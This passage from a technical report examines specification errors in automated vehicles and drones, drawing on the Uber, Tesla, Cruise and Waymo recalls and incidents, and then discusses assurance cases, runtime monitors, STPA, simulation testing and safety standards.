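| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded its record of her movement each time it changed her class. When it kept one class long enough to build up a new history, it assumed that an object of that class would follow the lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car.

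### One second without braking

Uber had a separate rule for emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the hazard was still there after the delay, the car braked up to the two limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

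Under these conditions, a real emergency nearly always ends in the gradual slowdown unless the obstacle moves. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 28 metres ahead, stopping in time requires 20²/(2·28), or about 7.1 m/s². This is just over the limit, so the software waits. A second later the obstacle is 8 metres away and stopping would require 25 m/s², so the car only slows gradually.

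In Tempe the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed by about 4 mph in the last 1.2 seconds, and it was already slowing for a planned right turn. Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because 1.2 seconds of braking, with the force increasing at the permitted rate, takes only about 3.6 m/s (8 mph) off the car's speed.

The sensors and software reported no failures. The car did what Uber had designed it to do, so it would have hit the pedestrian even if the code had implemented that design perfectly. The perception system was also partly at fault, because the software might have predicted the crossing if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of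 the last six seconds.

The specification may still have been a cause despite her inattention, because the braking rule depended on an alert operator taking over. The software did not alert her when the one-second delay began. Uber also had evidence that operators were not always alert, since infrequent checks of in-car video had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. In the autumn of 2017, the company had nevertheless reduced each car's crew from two people to one.

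### What Uber already knew about jaywalkers

Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. Yet the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to investigators quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The operators already knew about the missing case, so more miles on the same route would not have helped unless somebody turned what they saw into a requirement.

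The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could have acted as an independent monitor. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because Volvo's radars and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a closed-course reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

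Uber changed all the rules described above. Its software can now predict that a pedestrian will cross anywhere, keeps an object's history when its classification changes, and brakes without the delay even if braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also let braking build up four times as fast. If the deceleration limit stayed at 7 m/s², braking for 1.2 seconds would now reduce the car's speed by about 16 mph instead of 8. The company also found a way to keep Volvo's braking system on, and put a second person back in the car.

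In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. That version also recognised her as a pedestrian at 88 metres, so the simulation does not separate the effects of better rules and better perception. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

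### Tesla's deliberate rolling stop

In the Tempe crash, the wrong rules mattered only in combination with other failures. Tesla's 2022 recall is a simpler case because the company had deliberately specified the behaviour it later withdrew. Its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software could take a car through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop, without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

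1. The driver had enabled the function.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla does not report that the code departed from this list of conditions. A test that placed a pedestrian at the junction and checked that the car stopped would have passed, as would a test that checked that the car rolled through an empty junction at 5 mph. Tests could not expose the error because the behaviour NHTSA objected to was the expected result.

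The fourth and fifth conditions depend on what the software detects, so a cyclist it misses does not prevent the car from rolling. A full stop gives the sensors more time to find the cyclist, and the exception removes that time in the cases where a detection error would be most dangerous.

Tesla introduced its rolling-stop function in October 2020. The company discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and the remedy was a software update that disabled the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function.

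Whether this was a specification error is disputed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes the recall as proactive. The specification captured what the company wanted, and many human drivers also roll through stop signs, but traffic law forbids it. Validation could not have settled the question, because Tesla and its regulator wanted different things.

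### Cruise's decision to pull over after a collision

A car can also stop correctly but move again too soon. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 6 metres with her trapped underneath, seriously injuring her.

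Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the crash and published a redacted version of its report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in it:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. The car has accelerated to about 13.5 mph. |
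| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane, in view of the car's camera. |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. The car is moving at 18.4 mph. |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over. |
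| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good. |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a collision the software would pull the car over out of traffic in many cases and keep it where it was in others. The choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this frontal impact as a side impact, so it ordered the car to pull over. Cruise later added that a map error had contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

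The cause is mixed. If the rule was to stay still after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, it was sensible, but the software assessed the impact wrongly and so failed to apply the rule. Koopman reports that Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and that the car's body partly hid the woman from its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Such errors are foreseeable, but the designers let the car act on its assessment within a twentieth of a second, without first locating the pedestrian.

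The rules were also inconsistent. Before the impact, the software no longer reliably recognised the woman, but it braked for the occupied space ahead because the object might be a vulnerable road user. After hitting that object, it drove on without applying the same caution. If the rules had required the car to wait after any such collision until a person had looked at the scene, it would have stayed still even though the software had misclassified the impact.

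Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the design. Pulling over is supposed to achieve what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", which in practice means a stable stop. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk in this condition is not necessarily as low as possible.

### Why Cruise's checks came too late

Cruise's remote assistants could see and hear what was happening around the car. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. This supervision was useful for slow problems, such as a blocked street, but the software could start a dangerous manoeuvre long before an assistant could respond.

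A check on the car's own motion did help. The woman's body held the car back, one front wheel spun, and the wheel slip put the car into a mode that ended the manoeuvre. Without this check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The software reacted to the abnormal motion but never recognised that somebody was trapped. Koopman also found that Exponent described the response as an "immediate stop" in one place and as slowing gradually to a stop in another. The car took three seconds to stop, which fits the second description.

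Road testing was unlikely to expose the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had used the affected software since October 2021. Simulation could have covered the case sooner, but only if someone had thought to include a pedestrian lying low in front of the car. Cruise ran extensive simulations of similar situations after the crash.

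Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that, with its update, the car would have stayed still. It did not explain whether the update improved the classification of impacts, changed the rule for pulling over, or both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* lists only "NR" ("not reported") under "Description of the Cause". The repair therefore does not show which kind of error it was. Entries in bug trackers have the same problem.

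The recall also left out what happened before the impact. The car gained about 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken California law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. This looks like a missing case, although no filing confirms that Cruise lacked a rule for it.

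Cruise says that its car "unavoidably struck her" in the first impact. But according to Koopman's reading of the figures in Exponent's report, the car would have avoided contact completely if it had braked the moment she entered the lane.

### Waymo's priority for buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave its cars conflicting rules for school buses. A car must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay there until the signals end. Waymo had also designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In late 2025 some cars stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then drove on because the software had calculated that they might be in the way.

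According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as impeding a bus whose passengers were still getting on or off.

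Each rule was reasonable alone, as with the drone's low-battery and crowd rules, but the specification apparently did not give remaining still the higher priority when both applied. The report's field for the cause is blank, so the best evidence is the repair. Waymo changed the software so that it "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over remaining still for a school bus. This points to the rules, although one could also blame the new predictions, since a bus with its stop arm out does not need anyone to clear the road.

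Waymo's existing rule for buses became dangerous when engineers changed the system's predictions. Testing the new predictions alone would probably not have revealed the danger, and engineers had no obvious reason to retest the rule because it had not changed. Waymo does not describe the tests it ran before the release.

Waymo's monitoring on the road detected the failures, but only after they had happened. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past while the bus's stop arm was still out. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the rate of such events, which a safety indicator is meant to track. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo car that passed a school bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September according to NHTSA. Waymo began installing the repair on 5 November and finished on 17 November. It knew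 of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions, and in December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

### A remote assistant's wrong answer

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the repair. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. Its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

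The remote assistant made the immediate error, but the specification may also have been at fault. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. If one mistaken answer is enough to release a car that has stopped correctly, the rule treats remote assistants as more reliable than the car's own perception. That may be true on average, but the rule could still be unsuitable for school buses, because leaving too early could hit a child while waiting too long only causes a delay. Without seeing Waymo's rule for such questions, outsiders cannot tell whether this was a specification error or a human mistake that a sensible design failed to catch.

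### Floods and freeway construction zones

Two more Waymo recalls in 2026 concern how its cars respond to a hazard in their lane. In May, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. Because the cars had detected the water, the fault was probably in the rule for responding to it, though the report's wording could also describe an implementation error. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure.

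The second recall followed incidents in freeway construction zones. In the Phoenix area, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from the company's filing. Waymo had restricted its freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents, according to the chronology quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

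In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that its cars entered the zones because the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zones, or both. The test gives a different result for each explanation. If the software recognised the zone but ranked another hazard above it, the car would still have entered even if the code had followed the ranking perfectly. If the software did not recognise the zone, perception failed and the ranking may have been correct. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, so perception played a part there. Waymo does not say how many of the 13 events each explanation accounts for, and the amended NHTSA filing of 2 July describes the defect in the same words.

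A better ranking is hard to write. An absolute ban on entering closed lanes would prevent a car from swerving into an empty one to avoid a crash, as a good driver might. But if every other hazard outranks the closure, the car could drive among road workers to get around a slow lorry. The specification has to compare the dangers in each situation, and a ranked list may be too crude for that.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. From 16 June, it updated the software to detect when a car is in a construction zone and to avoid entering one, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

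### California's freeway ban

The update did not end the problem. Waymo's newest recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes, and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car came up behind police who were holding back freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. It tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked its way.

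On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market, and that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted them in California.

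Waymo announced two further recalls on 20 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The manual traffic control recall involved cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped. Waymo had corrected this with a software update before it filed the recall. It still had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem at the end of November and was keeping its cars off freeways.

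No published account identifies the rule involved in the hand-signal or rolling-roadblock incidents, so they cannot be confirmed as specification errors. They may be, since the cars that moved off too early from a hand signal resemble those that moved off too early from a school bus, and a designer could easily forget an unusual closure such as a rolling roadblock. The repeated construction-zone incidents show only that the June repair was incomplete. Waymo might have corrected the ranking of hazards and still had a perception problem, or it might have written a rule for construction zones that did not cover every kind of lane closure.

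### How such cases reach the public

Investigators and regulators learn about a wrong rule mainly when it leads to an injury or when someone records the vehicle's behavior. The Tempe crash killed one person and the San Francisco crash seriously injured another, and each led to a long technical report. The bus in the January incident had cameras on its stop arms to record drivers who pass illegally. If a car followed an equally bad rule near a parked delivery van, there would probably be no citation and no video from outside the company. Investigators and regulators are even less likely to learn about rules that make a car too cautious, because a needless stop rarely counts as a safety defect.

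These cases cannot show what share of failures begins in the specification, because there is no matching count of crashes that began with coding errors, and companies can correct many faults of both kinds before anyone outside notices. All the cases involve cars on American roads, where recall reports are public. They are weak evidence about drones, which have different sensors and cannot stop at the side of a road.

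Larger collections of crash reports do not reliably show how the vehicles interacted, which an investigator needs to know to identify the rule a car was following. Dou and Bazilinskyy used a language model to extract data from 970 reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles in California between 2014 and 2026. The reports recorded the general type of collision, such as a rear-end crash, much more reliably than the details of the interaction.

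Companies also control much of the evidence. Koopman recommends assuming that the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA about the San Francisco crash, filed one and nine days later, did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. An investigator who had only those reports would not have known to examine the rule for pulling over.

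## Assurance practices that look beyond the written specification

Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, but the company's design had no rule for them. Checking the design alone could not have exposed this gap, because a solver tests only the assertions an engineer has written, and a realisability checker only compares the rules it is given with one another. To find a hazard that nobody wrote down, engineers have to compare the specification with something outside it, such as an argument for why the vehicle is safe, an analysis of how it could cause harm, simulated traffic, or records from vehicles in service.

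Rozier's *Specification* describes coverage checks, which are formal checks that come close to looking beyond the written specification. They look for parts of a model that no formula depends on. Companies have used them successfully, for example on the requirements for an aeroplane's control system. A coverage check might reveal that no rule mentions a drone's rotors after landing, but only if the model includes the rotors. A model of the take-off height limit contains no terrain, so the check would not reveal that terrain is missing.

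### Claims, evidence and objections

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, divides it into claims, evidence and argument. The claims identify which harms to consider and how much risk is acceptable. The evidence comes from analyses, reviews and tests, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claims.

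Traditional certification concentrates on evidence and leaves what that evidence should establish largely implicit. For example, the aviation standard DO-178B requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change its outcome. Rushby points out that it is hard to tell whether these tests are meant to show thorough testing, good requirements or the absence of unintended functions.

Rushby proposes writing the core of an assurance case as a theorem:

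A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Engineers can write an assurance claim in the form "Under assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, design S satisfies requirement R." They can then ask what evidence supports each assumption, what would make it false, and what would happen if it were.

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield later developed Assurance 2.0. It adds "defeaters", which are objections that would undermine a claim if true (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*). The team has to answer each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

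### A fragment for a landing monitor

Suppose a delivery drone can safely touch down at up to 1 m/s. Its landing monitor orders a go-around if the drone is descending faster than that and

height ≤ v·t + (v² − 1)/(2·a)

where v is the rate of descent, t the half-second the drone takes to react, and a its braking, assumed to be 2 m/s². The right-hand side is the distance the drone needs to slow to 1 m/s. At 4 m/s it comes to 2 + 3.75, or 5.75 metres.

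| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The drone never touches down faster than 1 m/s |
| Argument | The monitor always acts early enough for the drone to slow down |
| Evidence | A proof of the formula, and 200 test landings on an airfield |
| Assumption 1 | The height reading is the height above the landing place |
| Assumption 2 | The drone can brake at 2 m/s² or more |
| Defeater 1 | The landing place is a terrace 8 metres above the take-off point |
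| Defeater 2 | A cold battery and a heavy parcel halve the braking |
| Defeater 3 | A child runs under the drone |

The first defeater invalidates the safety argument if the monitor measures height from the take-off point. The reading is still 8 metres when the drone hits the terrace, so a drone descending at 4 m/s never reaches the 5.75-metre trigger. The test landings could not show this because the airfield was flat. A downward-pointing range sensor would solve the problem, although the team would then have to assume that it works over water and long grass.

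If the second defeater is true, the drone needs 9.5 metres to slow down. It starts braking at 5.75 metres, so it lands at about 2.9 m/s. The team could measure the braking in cold weather, or have the drone test its brakes higher up during each descent.

The child at the landing site is a different sort of problem, because every line of the argument can be true while the landing is still dangerous. The claim is too narrow, so the case needs another claim about keeping the landing site clear. An assurance case gives reviewers an obvious place to raise this objection, but someone still has to recognize that a child could be there.

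### Rushby's argument for monitoring the case

Rushby argues that engineers should derive monitors from the assurance case, including its assumptions, rather than from low-level software requirements. Developers of flight-critical software already test it so rigorously against those requirements that a monitor would rarely catch a violation. Each unit can also meet its own requirements while the aircraft as a whole is in trouble. Rushby expects most failures in certified software to come from violated assumptions.

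An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 illustrates the argument. Two computers managed the pumping of fuel between tanks. Both had known faults but met the minimum standard for flight. The one judged healthier was responsible for sending commands, but it could not put data on the aircraft's network, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. The backup did not start because the computers had not reported that both had failed. Two engines flamed out over Europe, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed at Amsterdam.

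Rushby traces the fuel shortage to faulty requirements, and a monitor that checked those same requirements would not have detected the fault. The suggested alternatives are to check that the pumps run at least once an hour, or that the tanks feeding the engines hold a minimum amount of fuel. The second check looks better because it detects a shortage whatever the cause. The first would have to observe the pumps rather than the computer's commands, which were correct throughout.

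Some assumptions are impossible to monitor directly. In August 2005, a unit that supplies flight data on a Boeing 777 restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed there would be at most one. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data. The unit could not monitor this assumption directly because it could not reliably identify faulty accelerometers, which it could otherwise have ignored.

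To catch errors in the specification, Rushby suggests recording how the software behaves in tests and raising an alarm when it behaves differently in service. The record has to come from tests because a model derived from the code would include the same wrong assumptions. An alarm may just mean that nobody tested the situation, in which case logging it is safer than starting a recovery. The log then shows engineers which situations their tests, and perhaps their specification, left out.

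The assumptions built into a monitor can also be wrong. In May 1997, the display system on an American Airlines A300 treated a real roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset itself. The pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from a violent upset.

These incidents support Rushby's diagnosis better than the proposed remedy. They show certified systems failing because of bad requirements and assumptions. But Rushby chose them afterwards, when it is easier to identify the check that was needed, such as the right fuel check after the engines have stopped. Rushby does not report building a monitor from an assurance case and finding an error with it.

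### Where a monitor's rules come from

Goodloe's *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* describes how NASA researchers have tried to look beyond the written specification. Citing Rushby's work, Goodloe concludes that monitor rules must come from system-level requirements, assumptions and safety analyses, and that experts in the field must first validate those requirements and assumptions.

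Goodloe gives the example of the rule "maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path", which is more precise than "do not hit a pedestrian" but may not be what the expert wanted. The rule forbids a car from waiting 3 metres behind another at a red light but allows it to follow 6 metres behind at motorway speed.

The monitor may also lack access to the data a rule needs. Goodloe reports that this often causes delays, and that engineers sometimes have to rewrite the specification to use only what they can observe. This rewriting can introduce specification errors. For example, an engineer who has no terrain map might replace "height above the ground" with "height above take-off", which would recreate the height limiter's error. Experts should therefore validate the rule again after any such change.

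Goodloe's team built one monitor from a formula that checks whether a planned turn keeps two aircraft safely apart. Other NASA researchers had already tested the formula in sophisticated simulations and proved it correct. The team then used an automated prover to confirm several simple theorems about the monitor's version of the formula. As printed, one theorem is true of any formula, because its conclusion repeats one of its premises. Another is false when the two aircraft are flying directly away from each other. Both are probably misprints, but a theorem true of any formula would provide no evidence about this one. Goodloe reports no error in the formula.

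### Missions that fail silently

In *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues monitored assumptions in real drone flights. Their software generates a flight plan from a temporal-logic formula, and the plan is guaranteed to complete the mission if the software's simplified picture of the world is accurate. If it isn't, the result can be a "silent mission failure", in which the drone completes every step and its user wrongly believes that the mission succeeded.

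In one search-and-rescue example, a drone photographs an area zone by zone, and the plan assumes that each picture covers its whole zone. If the drone tilts while taking a picture, it may miss a strip of ground where somebody is lying. The monitor therefore requires the drone to stay within a metre of its target point and to roll and pitch by less than 3 degrees until the picture is complete. From 30 metres up, a 3-degree tilt moves the centre of the picture by about 1.6 metres.

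Gorostiaga and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a small Parrot drone and in simulation. The monitor can log violations for review after the flight or trigger a new plan during it. However, its published rule for height requires only that the drone be above zero. A picture taken from 2 metres up would pass, although it shows far less ground than one from 30 metres. The planner may set the height in some other way, but the monitor would not detect a failure to do so.

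### Assurance 2.0 for a self-driving car

Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the British driving-software company Wayve have designed an Assurance 2.0 template for self-driving vehicles. It replaces the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the more testable claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. A "side claim" that the requirements are complete and correct justifies the replacement. Any dangerous specification error makes the side claim false, so a team using the template must defend a step it could otherwise take without comment.

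The template covers 15 stages of work, from gathering requirements to updating vehicles in service. Each stage has separate subcases for its materials, methods, tools, people and organisational setting, and each of these five has another subcase on how the team measured it. A full case therefore needs at least 150 subcases before anyone adds a defeater.

Chen and colleagues filled in parts of the template for Wayve's AV2.0, which drives with a single neural network. The evidence for the requirements consists of review and validation reports, audits, a score for the quality of the training data, and a report on whether stakeholders are satisfied. The evidence for the testers consists of their CVs and an assessment of their qualifications. These documents can show that qualified people approved the requirements, but the experiments on reading formulas suggest that approval is weak evidence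 that a rule is right.

The published worksheets also have no column for defeaters, the part of Assurance 2.0 most likely to expose a missing case. Chen and colleagues report no errors found with the template. Their study shows how to organise a very large argument about a car, and they acknowledge that its mostly qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence. They also warn that teams sometimes write a safety case to document decisions they have already made. A team that does this has little reason to look for objections.

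### Asking how each command could cause harm

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that can arise even when every component works as specified. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of which parts of the system control which others, including the people involved, and what feedback each receives. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the landing monitor's order to go around, the analysis might begin like this:

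| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The monitor does not give it when needed | The drone descends too fast towards a terrace |
| The monitor gives it when it is dangerous | The battery is too weak for another climb, and the drone falls |
| The monitor gives it too early, too late or out of order | The customer picks up the drone after landing and sets it down quickly |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The autopilot takes over again after a metre and repeats the same descent |

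In the third row, somebody is holding the drone half a metre above the ground and lowering it at 1.2 m/s. The formula gives 0.7 metres, so the monitor orders a go-around and the rotors start. Neither the proof nor the test landings would have exposed this hazard, because the formula is correct for a drone in flight and nobody specified that the monitor should switch off after landing.

Finally, the analysts work out how each unsafe command could come about, for example because the monitor has no signal that the drone has landed. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) cites a framework by Gautham and colleagues that turns such scenarios into monitors for data, networks and functions.

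The questions are more systematic than waiting for somebody to object, but they cover only the commands and people in the diagram. If the analysts leave out the customer, they will probably miss the hazard too. The resulting requirements can also contain errors, such as the two conflicts in the dressing robot's requirements. Chen and colleagues list STPA among the methods for analysing incidents after deployment, which is late to find a missing rule. Neither they nor Schubert and colleagues report how many specification errors STPA has found.

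### Simulations that mix risk factors

Engineers can also look for missing cases by simulating many situations and checking what the vehicle does, as Hollander (2025) recommends in the slides *Spec bugs*. The slides are one practitioner's view, and Hollander has a commercial interest as the founder of Foretellix, which sells tools for such testing. They give examples of "spec bugs", Hollander's term for specification errors, but no data on how many the method finds.

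The main idea is to test many risk factors together, each lightly, instead of exploring one in depth. A test might combine bad weather, an unfamiliar road layout, a failing camera and an aggressive driver. Hollander's example is a collision between a Cruise car and a fire engine that was on the wrong side of the road and going through a red light. Testers who examined each of these circumstances separately could miss the combination.

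Testing every pair of risk-factor values is practical even when testing every full combination is not. Suppose there are 20 risk factors with five possible values each. Testing every combination would take about 95 trillion runs. But there are only 4,750 ways to combine two values from different factors, and each run covers 190 of them, so a well-chosen set of a few dozen runs can include every pair. Such a set would include a drone with a low battery flying over a crowd, but it could miss a failure that needs four unusual conditions at once.

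The autopilot studies give some independent evidence for mixing. ArduPilot's documented range for maximum tilt looked safe in calm air, and testers found its unsafe values only when they added strong wind. Simulated drives also showed that the contracts for InterFuser defined a crash incorrectly. ISO has taken up the idea too in ISO 34502, its standard for scenario-based safety tests, which includes an annex on random testing to identify unknown critical scenarios (ISO, 2022).

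A simulation still needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Hollander describes a delivery robot that stood still and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. The robot would have passed checks for both collisions and near misses. Hollander suggests generalising from each such discovery, for example by asking who else a stationary vehicle could trap.

The problem may be greater for cars that learn to drive by imitating people. According to Hollander, their developers often start with almost no specification and add scenarios and checks as they go, so these in effect become the specification. A missing check is then a specification error that the simulator cannot reveal.

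### Indicators that test assumptions in service

No set of tests covers every situation a vehicle will meet, so engineers also need to check whether their assumptions hold in service. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. Schubert and colleagues describe these as measurements that a team attaches to claims in the safety case to see whether the underlying assumptions are true. Unlike a monitor, which reacts to a problem during a flight, an indicator usually collects results from many flights and may show that the argument in the safety case is wrong.

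For the landing monitor, the operator could record how hard each drone brakes. Suppose the safety case assumes that braking falls below 2 m/s² in at most one landing in 10,000. If this happens five times in the first 1,000 landings, the assumption is almost certainly false, even if no drone has been damaged. Confirming the assumption would take about 30,000 landings without a single case, because after n such landings the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n (with 95% confidence).

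Many important quantities are hard to measure. Schubert and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers want to know how often the car fails to detect pedestrians, but the car cannot count people it has not detected. Schubert and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as the perception system's estimate of its uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. These may help, but a network can be confidently wrong, as in the two failures that FAME's monitor missed, and an uncertainty score would probably have missed those failures too.

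Waymo's school-bus fault is the best evidence that indicators can expose a specification error. Engineers traced the fault after the rate of incidents rose, but by then cars had already driven past stopped buses. Indicators are therefore most useful if they track problems that occur before anyone gets hurt, and if the company responds to small changes.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 deals most directly with wrong specifications. ISO (2022) asks developers to set a criterion for acceptable risk, such as no more than one accident in a given distance, and to evaluate known and unknown scenarios against it. The expected evidence includes validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the remaining risk. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the goal as showing that the car is safe in known scenarios and sufficiently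 unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones.

The second part is hard to show. By the same 3/n rule, it takes about 30 million miles without a collision like Cruise's in San Francisco to show that such collisions are rarer than once in 10 million miles, and a major software change weakens the evidence. The 2022 edition added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release, which is a sensible response. That edition is still current, although ISO has marked it for revision and opened work on a new draft in July 2026.

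UL 4600 requires a safety case instead of particular tests. The most recent edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), developers need claims, arguments and evidence throughout the system's life, and both they and independent assessors check conformity. UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that the standard leaves the choice of technology open but prescribes topics the case must address. Such a list can remind a team of a situation it forgot, provided that the standard's writers thought of it.

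For drones, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition of F3269, covers the monitor in detail but addresses only briefly whether its rules are right. Once designers have worked out the monitor's coverage, bounds and trigger threshold, they can validate the requirements using "acceptable engineering practices", which the standard does not specify. It also defines a safe state as one within acceptable limits, and the bounds as acceptable limits that keep the aircraft in a safe state. These definitions are circular, so they don't help designers decide whether to measure a height limit from the ground or the take-off point.

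The standard's coverage formula has a related weakness, because any one monitor and any one recovery function are enough to cover a point. Over the valley, a monitor for lost radio contact and a working parachute could satisfy the formula, even though nothing there detects excessive height.

### The cost of writing things down

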